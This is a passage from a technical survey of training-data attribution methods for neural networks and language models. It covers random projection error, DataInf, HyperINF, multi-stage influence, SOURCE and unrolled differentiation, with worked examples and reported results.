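$$\lambda = \mu\left(1 - \frac{d_\mu(H)}{k}\right).$$

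In the example with 10,000 perpendicular gradients, $\lambda = 0$ and $k = 1{,}000$ give $\mu = 0.0009$. Adding $\mu$ to each eigenvalue of 0.0001 gives 0.001, whose inverse is the average self-influence of 1,000 found above.

Suppose a model has 100 steep directions with eigenvalue 10 and 10,000 flat directions with eigenvalue 0.1, and the damping is 0.1. The query gradient has a component of 1 along one steep direction and 1 along one flat direction. Training example X has the same gradient as the query, and training example Y's gradient has a component of 3 along that steep direction only.

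| Projection size $k$ | Effective damping μ | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2.98 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The effective dimension of this matrix is about 5,100. A projection with about that many rows still cuts X's score by 42%, and one with 100 rows reverses the ranking. These results are approximate averages, and the theorem is exact only in the limit where the matrix and the projection grow together. A single random projection adds noise, which could easily exceed the small gap in the last row.

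This relationship may also explain why TRAK's attribution accuracy sometimes fell when the projection grew. Wang, Deng and colleagues list TRAK's default damping as zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the formula sets $\mu$ to the value at which $d_\mu = k$, so the projection itself supplies the damping, and a larger projection supplies less. In their experiments, a projection to 8,192 dimensions did poorly when the damping was low, but larger projections did better than smaller ones once they tuned the damping. Their explanation is that a larger projected matrix is closer to singular, which is compatible with this one. They also found that TRAK and LoGra became more sensitive to the damping as the projection grew.

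The formula is useful because we can compute $\mu$ from the projected matrix alone. LeJeune and colleagues show that $1/\mu$ is approximately the average of $1/(s_i + \lambda)$, where $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the eigenvalues of $PHP^\top$. A user who sets $\lambda = 0.1$ and finds $\mu = 1.12$ knows that the projection is too small for the intended damping.

### Projecting the two sides of a layer separately

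The proofs above require the rows of the projection to be independent, but they are not when a method projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, as LoGra does. Hu and colleagues extend their results to this case when the layer's curvature is the K-FAC product $A \otimes S$ of an input factor and an output factor.

Without damping, the input projection must keep every direction of $A$ and the output projection every direction of $S$. With damping, the input projection needs a number of rows proportional to the effective dimension of $A$ at damping $\lambda/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. The condition for the output projection is the same with $A$ and $S$ exchanged. The rescaling arises because each eigenvalue of the layer is a product $\alpha\gamma$ of one eigenvalue from each factor, and

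$$\frac{\alpha\gamma}{\alpha\gamma+\lambda} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lambda/\gamma}.$$

A direction of $A$ therefore matters most when paired with the steepest direction of $S$. The proof splits the total error into the input projection error, the output projection error and the product of the two, then bounds each.

Each of the two projections must reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, so the size of each grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and their product grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. For example, ignoring constants, if each factor has an effective dimension of 16 and the whole layer 256, a single projection to 4,096 numbers gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{256/4096} = 0.25$. Two projections to 64 numbers each, also 4,096 values in total, give $\varepsilon = \sqrt{16/64} = 0.5$. Matching the single projection would take 256 numbers on each side, or 65,536 values. Hu and colleagues argue that a better analysis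 would not close this gap, but their lower bound covers only projections with independent rows.

Two-sided projections are often worth the extra size because they avoid storing one huge projection matrix. *LoRIF* reports gains from larger projections on GPT-2, which suggests that two-sided projections are still too small in practice, even though a curvature estimate with far fewer directions than the projected size was nearly as accurate as the full one.

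### Leakage from outside the training gradients

The guarantees so far assume that both gradients lie in the span of the training gradients. With the empirical Fisher, every training gradient used to build the matrix does, but the gradient of a new query usually has a component outside the span. That component contributes nothing to the true score, with or without damping, because applying the inverse leaves it perpendicular to every training gradient.

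Perpendicular gradients may no longer be perpendicular after projection. Suppose a model has two parameters, the curvature is 1 along the first and 0 along the second, the training gradient is $(1,0)$ and the query gradient is $(0,1)$. The true score is 0. If $P$ is the single row $(1,1)$, both gradients become 1, the projected curvature is 1, and with damping of 0.1 the score is $1/1.1 = 0.91$, the same as if the query were identical to the training example.

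Hu and colleagues call this error leakage. For $m$ queries, they prove that if $k$ is at least a constant times $(r + \log(m/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, the leakage for each query is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert q_\perp\rVert\left(\frac1\lambda + \frac{2\lVert H\rVert}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

where $q_\perp$ is the part of the query gradient outside the span and $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest eigenvalue. The proof needs $P$ to nearly preserve lengths within the span and to keep $q_\perp$ nearly perpendicular to it. The number of queries hardly matters, since a thousand of them add only about 7 to $r$.

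But $k$ now depends on the rank $r$ even with damping, and the effective dimension was supposed to remove that dependence. The bound is also very loose. With a largest eigenvalue of 10 and damping of 0.1, the bracket equals 2,010, but the damped inverse can multiply a vector's length by at most 10. The result shows that leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, but it does not give a usable projection size.

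Leakage matters most when the damping is small and when the query is unlike the training data, so that its gradient lies mostly outside the span. It disappears if the curvature matrix has full rank. The K-FAC matrix has full rank if both of its factors do, but the empirical Fisher cannot have full rank when the model has more parameters than training examples.

### Choosing the projection size and the damping

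Hu and colleagues tested the theory on logistic regression and a small fully connected network for MNIST digits, and on ResNet-9 for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Each test used 5,000 training examples, 500 held-out queries, the empirical Fisher and five random draws of a sparse projection. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so at moderate damping the effective dimension was far below the maximum rank of 5,000.

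They divided the error by the right-hand side of the guarantee, leaving out $\varepsilon$, and took the 95th percentile over pairs of gradients. This percentile began to fall once $k$ was about as large as $d_\lambda$, as the theory predicts. Because the queries were held out, the measured error includes leakage, which also shrank quickly as $k$ grew.

More damping made the error smaller, but part of this is automatic. The score shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, while the undamped quantities in the denominator stay the same. The damping with the smallest error was therefore not the best for attribution, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) peaked at an intermediate value. The paper recommends choosing the two settings in order:

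1. Fix a large projection, try several values of $\lambda$ on a small validation set, and keep the one with the highest LDS or other target measure.
2. With that $\lambda$ fixed, increase $k$ to about $C$ times $d_\lambda$. In these experiments, a $C$ between 10 and 100 was enough.

Choosing $\lambda$ by LDS requires retrained models. The selection rule of Wang, Deng and colleagues could replace this step, but Hu and colleagues did not test the combination. The range for $C$ is also wide. If $d_\lambda$ is 100, the upper end requires 10,000 numbers per gradient, twice the number of training examples in these tests. Experiments this small provide little evidence about the right $C$ for millions of examples.

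### Where real pipelines depart from the theory

Neither of the two main guarantees covers the methods that scale furthest. One guarantee requires a projection with independent rows, and the other allows a two-sided projection but assumes the curvature is a Kronecker product. LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF combine two-sided projections with a curvature estimate that is not a Kronecker product. The theory also excludes EK-FAC, because correcting the eigenvalues breaks the product structure. Hu and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

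The theorems assume a random projection matrix drawn independently of the curvature, but some pipelines choose the projection from the data, as LoGra does when it starts from K-FAC eigenvectors. The leakage result for two-sided projections assumes that each query gradient in a layer is a single outer product, which is not true of a transformer's gradient for a whole sequence. A developer who estimates the curvature from a sample of the corpus will also score many training examples whose gradients lie partly outside the range of that estimate, where the guarantees for training gradients do not apply.

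All of these results compare the projected score with the unprojected damped score, not with the effect of retraining. By this measure, losing directions with eigenvalues far below the damping does no harm. If those directions help predict the effect of retraining, as the ASTRA experiments suggest, the developer has to lower the damping, which requires a larger projection. In the model with 100 steep and 10,000 flat directions, reducing the damping from 1 to 0.01 raises the effective dimension from 1,000 to about 9,200. Even with $C = 10$, the rule would then require 92,000 numbers per gradient, nine times as many as the model has parameters. Random projection saves space only when most eigenvalues are well below the damping.

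## How is influence computed when only low-rank adapters were trained?

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains few parameters, so its gradients are small without any projection. It freezes the model's weights and adds a trainable product $BA$ to selected weight matrices, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, from 1 to 64 in the experiments below. In RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, the value matrix in each attention layer is 1,024 by 1,024, or about a million weights, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 8,192. At 4 bytes per entry, the curvature matrix takes up 4.4 terabytes for the full value matrix and 268 megabytes for the adapter. With adapters on all 24 value matrices, the gradients of 4,500 training examples fit in 3.5 gigabytes.

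### Deriving DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid building even the adapter's small curvature matrix. For one layer, let $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ be the training gradients with respect to the adapter. The method starts from the damped empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels instead of sampled ones, and writes it as an average of $n$ simple matrices:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n S_i, \qquad S_i = g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

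The exact calculation inverts the average. DataInf averages the inverses instead:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i S_i\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac1n\sum_i S_i^{-1}.$$

Each $S_i$ is a multiple of the identity plus one outer product, so the Sherman-Morrison formula, the simplest case of the Woodbury identity, gives its inverse directly:

$$S_i^{-1} = \frac1\lambda\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right).$$

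Let $q$ be the query gradient, which Kwon and colleagues average over a validation set. The score of training example $k$ is then

$$\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{\lambda_\ell}\left(q^\top g_k - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(q^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda_\ell + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right),$$

where the gradients inside the brackets are those of layer $\ell$. The first term is the plain gradient dot product. The second subtracts the part of it that runs along directions the query and example $k$ share with the other training gradients.

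The program needs only dot products. It goes through the training gradients once to build the iHVP and again to score them. For $L$ layers with $D$ adapter parameters each, the resources it needs grow as follows.

| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | $nD^2L + D^3L$ | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA with stored matrices | $nD^2L$ per iteration | $D^2$ |
| LiSSA with dot products | $nDL$ per iteration | $D$ |
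| DataInf | $nDL$ | $D$ |

Kwon and colleagues list only the slower version of LiSSA in their main comparison, but they ran the faster version. DataInf's advantage over the faster version is that it needs no iterations.

### What the swap gets wrong

Suppose a layer has one parameter, two training gradients equal to 1 and 3, and damping of 1. The average squared gradient is 5, so the exact inverse is 1/6, or 0.167. The swapped version inverts before averaging, so it averages 1/2 and 1/10 and gives 0.3, which is 80% too high. It would be exact if the two gradients were equal. The swapped version is never too low in any direction, because for positive numbers the average of the reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, and the same holds for positive definite matrices like these.

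With many parameters, the error is simpler to describe. After both inverses are rescaled by $\lambda$, the exact one multiplies the query gradient's component along each eigenvector of the undamped matrix by $\lambda/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. DataInf multiplies the component along each of its own eigenvectors by $1-\mu_j$, where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the average of $g_ig_i^\top/(\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2)$. Each matrix in that average has a trace below 1, so the $\mu_j$ add up to less than 1. DataInf can therefore shrink the query gradient by more than half along at most one of these eigenvectors per layer.

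If a layer has 8,192 adapter parameters and its 1,000 training gradients are perpendicular and of length 1, the damping rule that Kwon and colleagues use, a tenth of the layer's mean eigenvalue, gives $\lambda = 0.000012$. Apart from a common factor of $1/\lambda$, the exact inverse keeps 1.2% of a query component along any of these gradients, while DataInf keeps 99.9%. DataInf is therefore almost the same as a gradient dot product in this layer. It differs much from the dot product only when many training gradients point the same way, in which case it shrinks the query's component along their shared direction.

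The paper's error bound describes the problem less well. It states that the spectral norm of the difference between the two inverses (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is at most of order $D^2$, provided that the gradient entries and the damping are bounded. The proof gives

$$\frac{2}{\lambda^3}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\mathrm{Tr}(S_i)+\mathrm{Tr}(\bar S)\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the $S_i$. The bound grows with the number of parameters, the size of the gradients and, most steeply, with smaller damping. Kwon and colleagues conclude that DataInf suits LoRA because adapters have few parameters per layer, though they say the bound may be pessimistic.

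The theorem's error bound is very pessimistic. All eigenvalues of both inverses lie between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so the difference between the inverses cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, however many parameters the layer has. In the one-parameter example, the true error is 0.13, this simple limit is 1, and the paper's bound is 320. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that fewer parameters mean a smaller error. An earlier line of the proof is more informative. It bounds the error by the average squared distance between each $S_i$ and $\bar S$, which is zero when all examples have the same curvature.

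### Experiments with DataInf

Kwon and colleagues tested DataInf by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with low-rank adapters on four two-class language tasks, after flipping 20% of the training labels. They correlated each method's scores with the scores obtained by inverting each layer's damped empirical Fisher exactly. On a paraphrase task with rank 1, the correlation was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. DataInf was ahead at ranks 1, 2 and 4, but its correlation generally fell as the rank rose. Even at rank 1, which should favor DataInf most, its scores left more than half of the variance in the exact scores unexplained.

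In the second test, the team ranked training examples by how much they raised the validation loss and checked whether the mislabeled ones came first. DataInf did better than LiSSA and the dot product on all four tasks, and about as well as the exact inverse. On the question-pair task, scoring 4,500 examples took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and 11,279 seconds (about three hours) with the exact inverse. DataInf sometimes beat the exact inverse, which also suggests that finding wrong labels is a poor test of how well a method approximates the inverse. Kwon and colleagues point out that a correctly labeled but ambiguous example can also have a large influence.

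The third test used larger models. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat on sentence transformations and on arithmetic word problems, each with ten classes, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 on images in three styles and images of 31 subjects. A good method should give its highest scores to training examples in the query's class. In the table, recall is the share of same-class examples among the $s$ highest-scoring examples, where $s$ is the number of training examples per class.

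| Task | Dot product, recall | DataInf, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Word problems, answer only | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Word problems, with reasoning | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image style | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subject | 0.210 | 0.315 |

The word problems show the largest gain. All ten classes are short arithmetic questions in a similar format, so their gradients may share one strong direction, which is the only kind of curvature DataInf can correct strongly. But class membership is a weak proxy for influence, because the problems within a class come from one template with different numbers, and a search for shared words would probably separate the classes too.

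### Why LiSSA did so badly

Kwon and colleagues ran LiSSA for 10 iterations without the scaling factor, so the iteration diverges along any direction with a damped eigenvalue above 2. If the eigenvalue is 3, the result after 10 iterations is 683 times the gradient component, when the correct value is a third of it.

When eigenvalues are small, LiSSA instead converges too slowly. For eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.0001, the correct multipliers are 100 and 10,000, but after 10 iterations LiSSA gives 10.5 and 11.0. It treats the two directions almost alike, as a dot product does. Kwon and colleagues saw both failures on the large models. LiSSA produced invalid values in some runs, and after they rescaled the gradients, its results matched those of the dot product. They suspected that the causes were LiSSA's iterative nature and the size of the models.

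By Klochkov and Liu's rule, 10 steps are too few for LiSSA to converge. With damping at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, LiSSA would need 22 steps even if all the eigenvalues were equal, and about 2,000 if the largest were 100 times the mean. At roughly 7 seconds per step, 2,000 steps would take nearly four hours on the question-pair task, longer than computing the exact inverse. The experiments therefore understate how much faster DataInf is than a converged LiSSA, and they provide little evidence about which of the two is more accurate.

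EK-FAC would have been a stronger baseline. An adapter consists of two linear layers, one multiplying the input by $A$ and the other multiplying the result by $B$, and EK-FAC applies to each. Kwon and colleagues left it out because they doubted that adapter gradients have the form it requires, and because no public code existed at the time.

### HyperINF

Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2024), in *HyperINF*, compute the inverse accurately but invert a smaller matrix. They use Schulz's iteration, which improves a guess $X_t$ for the inverse of a matrix $M$:

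$$X_{t+1} = X_t\,(2I - M X_t).$$

If $R_t = I - MX_t$ is the error at step $t$, then $R_{t+1} = R_t^2$. The error therefore shrinks to zero if the first guess has an error with norm below 1. When inverting the number 6 from a first guess of 0.1, the next guesses are 0.14, 0.1624 and 0.16656, and the error falls from 0.4 to 0.16, 0.026 and 0.0007.

If the first guess is a small multiple of the identity, $t$ iterations of Schulz's method give the same answer as $2^t$ LiSSA steps with exact products. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 iterations of their method, equivalent to about 33 million LiSSA steps, and compared it with 10 steps of LiSSA, following the DataInf code.

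Each Schulz iteration multiplies full matrices, however, so the program has to build the curvature matrix. For a thin matrix with 1,024 rows and 16 columns, the block has 268 million entries. HyperINF keeps the gradient $g_i$ in its original shape, $d \times r$, and uses

$$\bar G = \frac1n\sum_i g_i g_i^\top,$$

which has only $d$ rows and about a million entries here. The same inverse applies to all $r$ columns of the query gradient. The memory no longer depends on the rank, and the time for the inversion falls from order $r^3d^3$ to $d^3$. A standard direct solver could also invert a matrix with 1,024 rows quickly, so most of the saving comes from the smaller matrix. Schulz's iteration suits GPUs, which multiply matrices fast. In the team's timings, HyperINF was the fastest of the three methods on a GPU and the slowest on a CPU.

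The smaller matrix is correct if the columns of each gradient are independent, identically distributed and zero on average, which Zhou and colleagues call an idealized assumption. It is clearly false for a single token, because the gradient of $B$ is then an outer product and its columns are multiples of one another. HyperINF in effect keeps the curvature along the long side of the adapter and treats its $r$ internal coordinates as interchangeable and uncorrelated. In a test at rank 8, HyperINF detected mislabeled data about as well with the smaller matrix as with the full empirical Fisher. At higher ranks, the computation with the full matrix ran out of memory.

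Zhou and colleagues support the claim that Schulz's iteration converges with a test on synthetic matrices, built from random vectors with damping of 0.01. They compared each method's result with the exact answer. HyperINF, which uses Schulz's iteration, always reached a low error, while LiSSA often diverged. LiSSA was missing the scaling factor, and without it the largest eigenvalue must be below 2 for LiSSA to converge. In 512 dimensions, that eigenvalue is about 6.8 with 200 random vectors and about 1.4 with 12,800, which is consistent with LiSSA converging when there were many vectors.

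The mislabeled-data test was repeated on real models, using RoBERTa-large with rank-16 adapters on six language tasks. The table shows the percentage of mislabeled examples found by inspecting the highest-ranked 20% or 40% of the training set.

| Method | Inspecting 20% | Inspecting 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20 | 40 |
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 36.4 | 46.0 |
| Gradient dot product | 49.5 | 57.7 |
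| DataInf | 51.7 | 61.1 |
| HyperINF | 57.7 | 71.9 |

DataInf did only slightly better than the dot product, as expected if it barely changes most directions. HyperINF did best on five of the six tasks.

The evidence from data selection is weaker. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 20% of examples that each method rated most helpful. Average accuracy on four reasoning tasks was 48.1% for HyperINF, 47.1% for DataInf and 46.1% for random selection. On three of the tasks, the models were barely better than guessing. One of these has two possible answers, and accuracy on it ranged from 51% to 56%.

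### How different are adapter scores from dot products?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared DataInf's formula with 11 other ways of scoring training examples, including three based on plain gradients. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

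Schoenegger and Roth found that DataInf's scores had a negligible average correlation with gradient similarity across the full ranking. But a small classifier given one method's scores correctly predicted which of two documents the other method would rank higher far more often than chance. They conclude that methods can agree on pairs while disagreeing on the whole ranking, and that a low correlation need not rule out using one method in place of another.

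The pairwise accuracy suggests a different reading, that the average correlations are near zero because the two methods' orders agree on some queries and run opposite on others. The paper fits a separate classifier for each query, with one input and no intercept, so the classifier can do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75% then means a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5 for that query. Sign conventions may contribute to the reversals, because the paper's influence formula has a minus sign that its dot products lack. The pairwise test counts a reversed order as success, but a reversed order would badly mislead someone who reads only the top ten examples.

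The agreement also varied by dataset. On general instruction-following data, gradients rescaled with the optimizer's statistics predicted DataInf's choices only 56% of the time. The study did not retrain any models, so these figures don't show which method is right.

### Reaching the pretraining data

Influence scores computed on the adapter weights cover only the fine-tuning data, because pretraining documents shaped the frozen weights before the adapter existed. It is still possible to compute a pretraining document's gradient with respect to the adapter, but the resulting score estimates the effect of adding that document to the fine-tuning set. If a fine-tuned model outputs a fact learned in pretraining, the adapter scores cannot identify the source.

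*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces a pretraining example's effect through both pretraining and fine-tuning. It extends a 2020 method by Chen and coauthors for a frozen language encoder with a classifier on top. The extended method is for models whose weights all change in fine-tuning, so it does not directly apply when only adapters were trained.

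Their derivation treats fine-tuning as minimizing the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2.$$

Giving a pretraining example $z$ more weight shifts $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ by the usual influence formula. Differentiating the condition for the minimum then shows how far $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ follows. Apart from the sign and a constant factor $\alpha$, neither of which depends on $z$, the score is

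$$q^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}),$$

where $q$ is the query gradient of the fine-tuned model, and $H_{\text{ft}}$ and $H_{\text{pt}}$ are the Hessians of the two training losses. Along a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, the fine-tuned weights follow a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the shift. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, that fraction is 0.01% where $h = 1$ and half where $h = 0.0001$. Fine-tuning erases the pretraining example's effect in directions that its own data determine, and leaves it in the flat ones. Ruis and colleagues, who also traced fine-tuned models back to pretraining, in effect left out this first inverse.

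Bao and colleagues replace both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and fit EK-FAC to one on pretraining data and to the other on fine-tuning data, which doubles the storage for the curvature. They limit the candidates to the documents whose sentence embeddings are closest to the query's. They apply the pretraining inverse to every candidate's gradient, although applying it to the query side would take only two solves per query.

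The developers of the tested models did not train with this penalty, so it is a modeling assumption. To justify it, the team measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights of two public models, BLOOMZ-560m and dolly-v2-3b. The change was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weight vector, and with $\alpha = 0.0001$ the penalty would have added about 1% or less to the final loss. These measurements show that the weights stayed close to their pretrained values, but they don't test whether the weights would follow a shift in the pretrained weights as the formula predicts.

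In the main test, the method had to find, for each factual question, the sentences that state the answer. On BLOOMZ-560m, the two-stage score beat ordinary EK-FAC influence, keyword search and gradient dot products when the damping was $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$. At $10^{-4}$, both influence scores were close to the dot product. The damping includes $\alpha$, so the best results correspond to an extremely weak pull toward the pretrained weights. Even the best scores were far from perfect retrieval. The sentences came from a separate Wikipedia-based dataset, and although 97% of the answers appeared somewhere in the pretraining data, the team did not check that the model had trained on those sentences.

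In one such search, the team looked for Wikipedia articles that influenced dolly-v2-3b's answer that fortune cookies originated in China. The most influential one they found says that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century.

For an adapter, the calculation would have two parts, because a shift in the frozen weights changes the output directly and also changes which adapter fine-tuning would have produced. The direct part requires only the query gradient with respect to the frozen weights and an EK-FAC fit of the base model. The indirect part requires the inverse of the adapter's small curvature matrix and the mixed second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss with respect to the adapter and the frozen weights.

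## Can the inverse Hessian be avoided?

The classical influence formula assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Damped Gauss-Newton influence avoids that assumption by estimating the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. The estimate still depends only on the final parameters, so it does not account for whether the example came early or late in training, how the learning rate changed, or whether the developer trained in several stages.

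EK-FAC also has errors that remain however much data is used to fit it. ASTRA corrects them, but it still computes how the final parameters respond to a change in the training data. Other methods avoid the inverse Hessian, some by following an example's effect through the training steps. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead samples parameters near the trained model and records which examples' losses rise and fall together.

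### Following one example through training

Suppose a developer trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using mini-batches of $B$ examples and learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$. Giving example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ shifts the parameters by $-\epsilon(\eta_k/B)\,g_k$ at each step that uses it, where $g_k$ is its gradient at that moment. The later steps then change this shift. If two runs differ by a small vector $d$ before a step, their gradients differ by about $H_k d$, so they differ by $(I-\eta_k H_k)d$ afterwards. Adding up what survives to the last step, $T$, gives

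$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k:\,z \in \text{batch } k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k.$$

This calculation is called unrolled differentiation. It contains no inverse and does not assume convergence, but it still needs the curvature at every step. In the two-parameter example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the shift along the steep direction at every step and shrinks it by 0.5% along the flat one. After 100 more steps, the shift along the steep direction is too small to measure, while 61% of the shift along the flat one remains.

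The formula is usually evaluated by backpropagating through the whole training run, which requires the parameters from every step. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, storing these parameters would take 2.8 petabytes. In 2024, the developers of SOURCE knew of no one who had done this exactly on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used REPLAY, an algorithm that computes the exact derivative by working backward through the training run. To test the predictions, they fixed the random seed and the data order, removed random 1% subsets of the training data, and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B after instruction tuning, where existing methods did no better than guessing.

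Part of that gap comes from how the methods are tested. The other methods estimate how an average new model would respond, whereas MAGIC uses the exact batches and starting point of the run whose response it predicts. A linear forecast is also much easier to get right when 1% of the data is removed than when half is. Still, the 0.96 result shows that a first-order estimate can be very accurate when the derivative is exact.

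Differentiating through training requires the training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, though a developer can often build a smooth version. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that each query needs its own derivative through the whole training procedure, but that derivative then predicts the effect for that query of removing any subset of the training data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the quantity the calculation carries backward overflows over a full training run.

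### SOURCE: a different function of the eigenvalues

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximate the unrolled formula with a method called SOURCE. They divide the run into a few segments, usually three. Within a segment, they treat the average Hessian, the example's average gradient and the learning rate as constant, and they treat different steps as statistically independent. The long product then becomes a power of one matrix, and the sum becomes a geometric series. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gradient by

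$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This is nearly the truncated Neumann series that gave ASTRA its damping rule. Each later segment multiplies the result by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ and $K = 100$, which Bae et al. use to illustrate the function, so the matching damping is $1/(\eta K) = 0.1$.

| Eigenvalue | Exact inverse | SOURCE | Damped inverse | Share that survives a later segment |
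|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.099 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 99% |

All three functions agree at the large eigenvalue. At the smallest eigenvalue, the exact inverse is 1,000, but 100 steps of size 0.1 can move the parameters by at most 10 times the gradient, and SOURCE stays within that limit. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore close to an ordinary damped influence function whose damping is set by the training schedule.

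Using several segments changes the scores more. Suppose a model trains on one dataset and then on another, each for 100 steps at this learning rate, with the curvature of the two-parameter example and all gradients equal to $(1,1)$. An example from the second stage scores 6.4 and one from the first stage 2.3, because the second stage removes the earlier example's effect along the steep direction and most of it along the flat one. Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula has a similar forgetting factor, but they derive it from an assumed penalty, whereas SOURCE computes it from the number of steps and the learning rate.

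EK-FAC suits this method because it already supplies eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so the program only has to apply a different function to each eigenvalue. EK-FAC's eigenvalues are also never negative, whereas a Hessian eigenvalue of −1 would make the forgetting factor $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which required six EK-FAC fits and six gradients per training example. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces this to three fits and three gradients per example.

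They tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, the largest being GPT-2. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than EK-FAC influence, TRAK and TracIn on every standard task. After averaging over ten models, it stayed ahead on all of them except CIFAR-10. Two harder settings gave it a clearer lead:

- In networks trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, EK-FAC influence fell behind TracIn, which uses no curvature, while SOURCE stayed ahead of both.
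- In networks trained on two datasets in turn, SOURCE was better at predicting the effect of removing data from the first. EK-FAC influence and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the team combined the two datasets for them.

In both settings, SOURCE computed from one model typically beat its competitors averaged over ten models. Setting the curvature to zero, as the earlier method Hydra does, hurt accuracy on FashionMNIST. ASTRA's more accurate solutions also improved SOURCE, so better curvature estimates remain useful even when a method avoids the inverse. Bergson's documentation page *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* ranks SOURCE somewhat above single-checkpoint influence functions and somewhat below MAGIC, but gives no measurements.

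### How far the unrolled estimate drifts

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where errors in unrolled estimates come from. To get the ground truth, they removed one example from a single mini-batch, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and recorded the change in validation loss. They did this with 200 training examples for each small image network and 50 for each language model.

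The largest correctable error came from the optimizer. The standard formula assumes SGD, but most developers train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the step. Removing an example changes both averages, which then affect later steps. The team's corrected formula, AdamW-influence, tracks the shift in the parameters and in both averages, but it takes three times as much computation and working memory. The table gives rank correlations with the ground truth.

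| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
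| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

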